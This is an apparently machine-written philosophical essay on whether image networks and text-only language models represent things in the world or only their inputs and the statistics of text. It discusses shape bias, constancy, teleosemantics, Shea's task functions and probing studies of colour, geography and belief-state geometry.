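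In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems with the original score. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The original test also considered only a few of the labels a network could give. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of them, ImageNet-trained networks gave the shape's label for 4% of the images and the texture's for 21%, so most answers matched neither. They built a new test with separate pictures of shapes and textures that people could recognise more reliably. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 on the old test to 0.49 on the new one.

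Models trained on much larger collections tend to be biased towards shape. Kim and colleagues found this bias in all the versions of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 they tested, although the old test had shown no clear bias in two of the three OpenCLIP models. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) compares 43 models and finds that those combining vision with language seem more shape-biased than their vision components alone. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that a training programme modelled on human visual development also produces shape-based vision.

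These results make it more plausible that a modern network's hidden layers mirror the shapes of objects, but they are weak evidence about whether the network's targets are distal. A network that relied on texture could still represent something in the world, since fur belongs to the cat as much as its outline does. A network that relies more on shape, meanwhile, may be responding to outlines in the image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may not capture three-dimensional form or changes of viewpoint, which the comparison between the mug and the plate would require. The tests also measure a network's answers, so they give only indirect evidence about distances in its hidden layers.

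### Constancy

People see a sheet of paper as white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends far more light to the eye in the sun. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, proposes a solution to the distality problem that relies on the mechanisms behind such cases, which produce the same state from very different inputs. Schulte argues that no particular retinal image can be the target, because many other images cause the same state, while the object is common to all those occasions.

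Schulte requires a state's target to be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of its normal causes. This rules out a long disjunction such as "image 1, or image 2, or image 3", and so on. If several causes are equally natural, the target is the most immediate one. For example, Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. On Schulte's account, the toad represents a red speck and not a potassium-rich snack.

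Garson objects that the naturalness requirement is ad hoc, since it excludes disjunctions by stipulation. Garson prefers Fred Dretske's 1986 answer, which relies on learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may later learn to recognise them by smell. Because the rat can keep adding signs, no fixed list of inputs gives the content of its state, but "rattlesnake" remains correct throughout. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, defends the original proposal against Garson. Either way, Dretske's answer would be of limited use for many image networks, because their weights stop changing after training, so they cannot add new signs.

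A more awkward case for Schulte is a hidden unit that responds to the ratio between two brightness values in an image. Suppose white paper reflects 80% of the light that falls on it, and the table underneath reflects 20%. In a room with 100 units of light, the camera receives 80 units from the paper and 20 from the table. In sunlight with 1,000 units, it receives 800 and 200. The ratio is 4 both times, so the unit would respond the same way in either light. But the ratio is a simple, non-disjunctive property of the image, and it is a more immediate cause of the unit's activity than the paper is. Schulte's own conditions then seem to make the image the target.

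### Selection history

Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and that its function depends on what selection favoured in the past. In Karen Neander's version, which Garson summarises, a state represents whatever its mechanism has the function of responding to. Evolution favoured toads that snapped at worms, so certain cells in the toad's midbrain have the function of responding to worms. The problem is that these cells also have the function of responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, because toads could respond to worms only by responding to those images.

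Neander counts the worm as the target, rather than the retinal image, because the image carries information about the worm but not the reverse. Shea regards this as a special principle that Neander has to add to make contents distal. Schulte's example of red insects suggests that the principle can also pick out a target that is too distal. The insects' redness carries information about potassium, so the toad would represent potassium, although Neander wanted perception to be about the surface properties of things.

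Ruth Millikan instead determines what a state represents by looking at how the behaviour it prompted helped ancestors survive. Toads survived because worms nourished them. The image on the retina provided no nourishment, so her account gives a much better reason to say that the toad's state represents the worm. But it requires a "consumer", a part of the system that acts on the state, and Shea argues that consumers are hard to identify when processing has many layers and feedback loops. In a deep network, everything after a middle layer could count as that layer's consumer.

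Training resembles selection in that it keeps the weights that reduce error. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training can select internal states for tracking the world when the training goal reflects facts about the world. However, Millikan chose the worm because the worm itself fed the toad, and that reason does not carry over easily to an image classifier. Once someone has photographed a dog and labelled the picture, the dog has no further effect on training, which adjusts the weights using only the pixels, the network's answer and the label.

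### Task functions

Shea's account starts with what a system achieves. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two requirements:

- **Robustness.** The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
- **Stabilisation or design.** Natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival has stabilised the outcome, or somebody has deliberately designed the system to produce it.

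A correlation or structural similarity determines content if it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The frog's task is to catch flies, and the cell's correlation with flies directly explains how the frog catches them. The cell's correlation with the retinal image explains this only because the image correlates with flies.

Shea also gives a practical test, which asks which correlation would most improve performance if it were stronger and most harm it if it were weaker. Suppose a robot learns to sort green apples and pears into two boxes, with a scale that signals each mistake. Its hidden pattern matches the type of image 99% of the time, and the type of image matches the fruit 90% of the time. If the two sorts of error are independent, the pattern matches the fruit 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 89.2% of the time. A perfect match with the image would raise the robot's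 success only to 90%, while a perfect match with the fruit would raise it to 100%. The test therefore favours the fruit as the target, even though the pattern correlates more strongly with the image.

This seems the most promising of the three answers for networks, because engineers can inspect the feedback and change it. But it implies that if an exact copy of the robot formed by chance, with no designer and no history of feedback, its patterns would represent nothing until its successes had begun to stabilise its behaviour, even though it would sort fruit just as well from the start. Shea accepts this odd consequence because, without a history, nothing determines whether an outcome is a success or a failure.

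The account also leaves some contents indeterminate. The frog's cell might represent a fly or a flying nutritious object, and Shea thinks that such a simple system cannot distinguish the two. The uncertainty is about which distal property the frog represents.

### What image labels stabilise

Shea applies the account to ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories, and concludes that its hidden units represent individual objects. But to give the network a clear task, Shea supposes that it has been trained to put the objects into boxes. An ordinary image classifier produces a label instead of moving objects, and the training program compares that label with a stored one.

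Suppose 5% of the training photographs show wolves, and the people who labelled them wrote "husky" every time. A network that named every animal correctly would match only 95% of the labels, so training would push it towards calling the wolves huskies, which could let it match them all. The feedback therefore stabilises agreement with the labels. When the labels are correct, agreeing with them coincides with being right about the animals, and nothing in the training distinguishes the two.

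Defenders of a distal target can reply that the labels depend on the animals, so a network could not match the labels so well without tracking animals. This is partly right, but people usually label photographs just by looking at them. If they mistake a toy dog for a real one, training rewards the network for answering "dog". The outcome that training stabilises is then something like picking out photographs that people would call pictures of dogs. This target explains the network's success more directly than either the raw pixels or the dog does.

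The engineers presumably meant to build something that recognises dogs, and that intention could still make dogs the target, because Shea's definition allows deliberate design to take the place of stabilisation. But the network's content would then depend on what the engineers had in mind, and Shea sets such cases aside when explaining how content can arise without an interpreter. A classifier might represent dogs only the way a compass needle represents north, because of what people want it for.

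The case for a distal target is stronger when the feedback comes from the objects themselves. The fruit-sorting robot's scale responds to the fruit and not to the camera, so a pattern that matched only the image would lead to mistakes that the scale could detect. If a program instead scored the robot using images from the same camera, the robot could score just as well by holding a photograph of correctly filled boxes in front of the lens.

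What the delivery robot's network represents depends on its training in the same way. If engineers trained the network only to predict the next camera image, the feedback stabilised accurate predictions of images, and the pattern for the locked door may represent only a view. If they also adjusted the network according to whether parcels arrived, the pattern survived training partly because it prevented wasted trips to a locked door. The door itself is then a better candidate for what the pattern represents, because a parcel's arrival depends on whether the door is locked, not on how the door looks.

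## Whether text-only language models represent the world or the statistics of text

A language model trained only on text takes in and produces words, and for most of its training a program checks its guesses against more words. It gets no feedback from objects such as doors or parcels. This makes the fifth premise, that the target is distal, harder to defend when the proposed target is a city, as with Llama-2, than when it is the robot's locked door.

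### An octopus on a telegraph cable

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that text alone cannot teach anyone what words refer to. As Williams retells it, two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus listens in. It knows no English, but it is good at detecting patterns and remembers which signals tend to occur together. One day it breaks the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with messages much like those the other would have sent. It may even reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut that it could connect with the signal. Bender and Koller think language models are in the same position.

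Williams points out that the octopus story is most persuasive if only causal or informational links can give a state its content. Structural similarity seems to be another way to do so, and the computer scientist Anders Søgaard appealed to it in a 2023 reply. He argues that words occur together in similar ways across languages because people everywhere write about much the same world. The pattern among the octopus's signals could then match the pattern among the things on the islands closely enough to show which signal goes with which thing.

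Søgaard's own example is a radio with a one-pixel camera that picks up talk programmes. The radio registers that "violet" and "purple" occur in very similar contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. Eventually its colour words have the same arrangement as the colours its camera can detect. If the two arrangements line up in only one way, the radio can match each word to its colour without anyone telling it.

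Søgaard also fitted a linear mapping from an image network's activation patterns to a language model's patterns for words, using a few image-word pairs. For new images, the right word was among the 100 nearest to the mapped pattern about 68% of the time, out of 79,059 candidates, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This is good evidence that the two networks share structure, but people had already matched the pairs used to fit the mapping.

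Unlike a text-only model, the radio has a camera, and it compares its colour words with colours rather than with, say, musical pitches. Newman's objection applies to anyone who tries to do without both. Søgaard's argument makes it plausible that text contains enough structure for somebody who can see colours to match them with words, but it doesn't settle whether a model that has only the words represents the colours.

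### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this structure in real models. They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the samples given that name and located the average in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then put each name into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the resulting activation patterns separately for BERT and two similar language models.

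Their first comparison was a representational similarity analysis. Its score, Kendall's τ, depends on questions such as whether red is more like orange than like blue. It is the share of these questions on which the two spaces agree minus the share on which they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, so it agreed with CIELAB on about 62% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. The match disappeared when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. They also fitted linear probes that predicted a sample's position in CIELAB from the patterns for its names, and subtracted what the probes achieved with shuffled colours:

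| Source of the patterns | Similarity score (τ) | Variation explained beyond the shuffled control |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Counts of words up to three places away | 0.17 | 0.71 |

Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes colour markedly better than simple word counts do. The table supports this only partly, because fastText matches the language models on the first measure and comes close on the second. The highest similarity score in the study, 0.33, came from a third model, RoBERTa, when given colour names on their own, but scores in that condition varied greatly from layer to layer.

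The errors also suggest that the match came from how people use colour words. Words that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" or "Black Death" matched less well, while words that often modify nouns matched better. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, perhaps because the objects they care about tend to be warm-coloured. CIELAB is a model of how colours look to people, so even a perfect match with it would be a match with human vision and not directly with the light that surfaces reflect.

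### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark worked on a much larger scale. They ran six lists of names through pretrained Llama-2 models, recorded the activation pattern at the last token of each name, and fitted linear probes to part of each list. The scores below are for names not used to fit the probes. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

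| Names | Number of names | R², smallest model (7 billion parameters) | R², largest model (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
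| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Nonlinear probes did little better. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that a probe might score well even if the model encoded only which country each place is in, because the probe could learn where the countries are from its training labels. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put places from the missing country in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned coordinates of its own.

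They also found single neurons whose activity varies with location or date. In the smallest model, they held one date neuron at a series of values while the model completed sentences about when a famous work was written, and the predicted decade changed. The neuron therefore affects what the model writes about dates, but it could do so whether it tracked the calendar or the vocabulary of different periods.

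Later work has confirmed this structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits a curve to one Llama-2 layer's activations for the release dates of 29,503 works, and a curved sheet to those for 17,381 places in the mainland United States. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) recovers chronological and spatial order from the output vectors of embedding models without training a probe.

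The more damaging follow-up is by Barenholtz, who used Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places and the same kind of probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with two kinds of fixed vector. The first is the average of the vectors for the words in a place's name. The second comes from Wikipedia and gives each article its own vector, based on the words around links to that article and on which articles link to one another, so it can distinguish two places with the same name.

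| Vectors | R² (latitude, longitude) | Correlation within countries (latitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.07 | 3,480 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.25 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.36 | 758 km |

The third column shows how well each probe orders places within the same country. All three do poorly, and Barenholtz argues that Llama-2's advantage comes mostly from putting places in the right country. Using only each place's country and always predicting that country's average position would score about 0.96, which is better than Llama-2. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every probe did worse than guessing the average.

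Word use can supply this kind of coarse sorting. Barenholtz found that the names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities. A probe can estimate longitude from these differences, even though they concern spelling and education.

Still, Llama-2's median error is less than a third of the better word vectors' error. When Barenholtz removed all information about country from Llama-2's activations, a new probe could order places within countries fairly well, with correlations of about 0.55. Also removing what the activations shared with the fixed word vectors lowered the correlations only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude. So Llama-2 has some finer geographic information that simple word vectors lack. Barenholtz accepts this, but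 notes that it could come from richer statistics of the same text.

### How word counts produce circles and maps

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) says that models learn "patterns in human language about the world, not patterns in the world itself". On this view, text shares some of the world's structure, for example because people write more about Portugal when they mention Lisbon, and the model resembles the world only as a by-product of learning the structure of text. Defenders of a distal target need to show that their explanation is better than this one.

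Karkada and colleagues make it precise by deriving the shapes from word counts. They start with the ratio *r* between how often two words occur near each other and how often they would do so by chance, and convert it into a score, 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1), which is zero if the words occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. A word-vector model with enough dimensions gives words vectors whose dot products equal these scores. The following invented figures for the four seasons are enough to produce a circle:

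| Pair | Ratio to chance (*r*) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A season and itself | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Neighbouring seasons | 1.22 | 0.2 |
| Opposite seasons | 0.67 | −0.4 |

These vectors have the required dot products, apart from rounding:

- winter = (0.77, 0, 0.45)
- spring = (0, 0.77, 0.45)
- summer = (−0.77, 0, 0.45)
- autumn = (0, −0.77, 0.45)

For winter and summer, for example, −0.77 × 0.77 + 0.45 × 0.45 is about −0.4. The third number is the same for every season. On the other two axes, the seasons lie on a circle in order. The circle follows from a single assumption, which Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry: a pair's score depends only on how far apart the two seasons are in the year.

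Real text nearly has this symmetry. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports that January and February occur together about as often as November and December. It extends the derivation to other symmetries, including one among the chords in Bach's chorales, and finds the predicted arrangement in a language model trained on chord sequences.

Historical years don't wrap around, so the derivation gives an open curve for them instead of a circle. For a map, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two US states depends only on the distance between their centres. The vectors' values along their main directions of variation should then rise and fall slowly across the country, like long waves. They found similar waves in word vectors, in text-embedding models and inside a language model. Linear probes recover coordinates so easily because a weighted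 sum of a few such waves can closely approximate latitude or longitude.

When Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of one month occurring near another from their statistics for English Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle therefore does not depend only on how often the months occur together. It can also be recovered from how often each month occurs near other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to reconstruct the order of the months, whereas the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which affects the frequency of many words.

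The model's circle comes from the text, but the text has that structure because winters are cold and people write about them. The derivation shows that the text has the same structure as the seasons it describes. We would expect this whether the model represents the text or the seasons, so the derivation is weaker evidence against the model representing the world than it first seems.

The symmetry is also a problem for Søgaard's reply to the octopus argument. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle can be matched to the months in 24 ways, since one can start at any month and go round in either direction. The shape alone therefore cannot determine which point is January. Other words could help, because "skiing" is associated with some months and not others, but identifying the months would then depend on the structure of a much larger part of the vocabulary.

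### Williams's test and the experiment on GPT-Neo

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model depends on its match with the world or its match with the statistics of text. Researchers would adjust a layer's activation patterns so that the relations among them fit the world more closely, and separately so that they fit the statistics of text more closely. If the model depends on the match with the world, improving that match should raise its performance more than improving the match with text, and worsening it should lower performance more.

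The experiment needs cases in which the facts about the world differ from the statistics of text. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja", although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Researchers could move the relevant patterns towards the true capital or towards the city mentioned more often with the country, and compare the results.

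Even a model that only predicts text might predict it better by using the true capitals, because most people who write "the capital of Australia is" go on to write "Canberra". Williams also imagines a model continuing a text by somebody who is bad at geography. The model might start from the correct capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. A model can therefore use facts about the world to work out which text is probable.

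The result will depend on which text statistics the researchers choose as the rival explanation. Simple counts of words that occur together favour Sydney, but counts of what follows "the capital of Australia is" favour Canberra. If success means predicting text, nothing could beat a perfect match with all the statistics that bear on the next word. The test can show that a match with the world explains more than a match with some particular set of word counts, but not that it explains more than everything in the text.

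Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of such an experiment. They gave GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, sentences that named a city's district and ended "is located in the country of". A probe on the model's twelfth layer estimated the place's latitude and longitude. Over 80 small steps, they changed the activation pattern so that the probe's estimate moved towards the true location, and in another run away from it:

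| Direction of the change | Change in accuracy | Change in how often the right country was among the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 |
| Away from the true location | −0.4959 | −0.6984 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses an internal model of space. They suggest that the improvement was small because the model was already close to its limit. The large drop is harder to interpret, because moving eighty steps away from the truth may produce patterns unlike any the model normally handles, and it would then fail whatever the patterns represented. Random changes had no effect in a separate test, in which a classifier named a city's country from the model's last layer, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for the sentences.

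In the classifier test, Chen and colleagues also moved the pattern for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the answer. This is better evidence than a general collapse in accuracy, because scrambling the pattern would not be expected to raise the scores for South American countries. But the result is as consistent with a model that encodes regions and countries as with one that encodes coordinates.

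Williams identifies two shortcomings in the experiment. Chen and colleagues changed only the match with real locations and did not compare this with improving or worsening the match with text. They also counted an answer as successful if it was true, but Williams thinks success should be measured by how probable the answer is as text, because GPT-Neo had been trained only to predict words.

### Moving Poland's capital

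Another example from Williams shows why the measure of success matters. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard and nobody has retrained the model. The model still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but it is as good as before if the task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

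A match with the world can explain the model's success only if some fact determines which of these tasks the model has. Williams, following Shea, looks for that fact in the history of feedback. In pre-training, the long first phase, the feedback depends only on how well the model predicts the next word. Nothing in this process discourages the most likely next word when it makes the sentence false. Pre-training therefore gives a model the task of producing probable text, even though probable text is often true.

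Many models are then trained further on human feedback. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers use its scores to train the language model. Reviewers may look for answers that are helpful, honest and harmless, which they can judge only by reading the answers as statements about something. Williams concludes that this training can give a model the task of producing true answers, because false ones score badly for being false. Researchers should repeat the two adjustments on a model trained this way and count how many of its answers are true.

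But reviewers can penalise only the mistakes they notice. If they haven't heard about Kraków either, they will prefer "Warsaw", and the training will strengthen that answer. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the activation patterns of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that further training redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

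Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic. Their "vector grounding problem" updates Steve Harnad's question of how the symbols in a computer program could have meaning of their own, and not just meaning that people read into them. They ask the same question about the vectors in a language model, and whether these are ever about things in the world, such as dogs or elections. They distinguish five things that people have meant by "grounding" and argue that only one, a connection with what words refer to, is essential to this problem. A model has this connection if its internal states carry information about the world and training selected them for carrying that information. In their view, text-only models can meet both conditions, and in limited domains pre-training may be enough.

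The claim about limited domains is most plausible where what is probable hardly differs from what is correct. For Othello-GPT, a move was a good prediction only if it was legal, so training could favour patterns that tracked the state of the board. Ordinary writing, by contrast, contains mistakes, fiction and jokes, and pre-training rewards predicting them as much as predicting facts.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their theory outside its proper domain. Theories that base content on selection gained their credibility from organisms that have to find food and escape danger. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and any connection they have with the world comes indirectly, through the people who rate their answers. An indirect origin alone doesn't disqualify a state from representing something,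 since a young toad also inherits its way of responding to worms. But the toad's ancestors benefited from eating worms, and GPT-Neo has never benefited from Warsaw in a comparable way.

The dispute is partly about how far back to trace the causes of the feedback. A reviewer who rejects "Sydney" as the capital of Australia does so because of a belief, but usually has that belief because Canberra is the capital. As with the mislabelled huskies, the fact and the belief differ as targets only when people are wrong, and in those cases training rewards answers that match the belief. This argument favours the sceptical paper's conclusion for questions that reviewers answer from memory. It is less convincing if they check each answer against an atlas, and it doesn't apply to feedback that bypasses human judgement, such as a test of whether a program the model has written runs correctly.

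*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that less depends on this than people assume. A system could deal competently with the world, and perhaps understand it, even if its internal states were about human beliefs. For example, someone who had learned geography only from a well-informed friend's opinions could still plan a good route.

### Beliefs about a hidden cause

Nobody can list all the causes that shaped ordinary text. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) avoids this problem by using artificial text whose cause the researchers built. In the main experiment, a simple program with three hidden states generated the text. At each step, it emitted a symbol and could change state, with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained a transformer on only the symbols, and it learned to predict the next one.

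An ideal observer who knew the program's probabilities could not see its state either, but could calculate the probability of each state and update it after every symbol. For example, imagine a diarist who lives in either Lisbon or Oslo, the two hidden states, and never moves. Each diary entry is "sun" or "rain". Suppose "sun" makes up 80% of entries from Lisbon and 40% from Oslo, and the two cities are equally likely at the start.

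| Entries so far | Probability that the diarist is in Lisbon | Probability that the next entry is "sun" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% |
| sun | 67% | 67% |
| sun, sun | 80% | 72% |
| sun, sun, rain | 57% | 63% |

With three hidden states, the observer's three probabilities add up to 100%, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For the program in the experiment, the points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a figure whose pattern repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers recorded the transformer's activation patterns for every input, looked for a flat projection of them that matched the triangle, and found one that closely resembled the fractal. The symbols themselves do not resemble the fractal, so this result is evidence that training to predict text can produce a structure that is not visible on the text's surface.

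But the activation patterns mirror the arrangement of the ideal observer's beliefs about the program's states, not the structure of the hidden cause, the program itself. The program has only three states, and three points cannot form a fractal. The text so far completely determines the observer's beliefs, whether or not they are right. If the diarist is in Oslo and happens to have two sunny days, the pattern still corresponds to an 80% chance of Lisbon.

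It doesn't follow that the pattern represents a belief. The ideal observer is a calculation, and no one in the experiment held those beliefs. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain is about the rain, even though it depends entirely on the forecaster's data. Similarly, the activation pattern could have the hidden state as its target and "probably Lisbon" as its content. The fractal would then mirror the range of things the pattern can represent about the hidden state, not the hidden state itself.

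Shea's test is to find which match would help the network most if it were better, and it supports this reading. An observer who has read two sunny entries gives "sun" a probability of 72%, but one who knew that the diarist was in Lisbon would give it 80%. On average, a network that matched the actual state would predict the next symbol better than one that matched the ideal beliefs perfectly.

We still can't tell from the symbols what kind of thing the hidden cause is. A second diarist might always live in the same city but be permanently either cheerful or gloomy, and write "sun" 80% of the time if cheerful and 40% if gloomy. Collections of the two kinds of diary would have the same statistics, so two networks, each trained on one collection, could end up with identical weights. If one network represents cities and the other moods, the difference must depend on where their training text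 came from.
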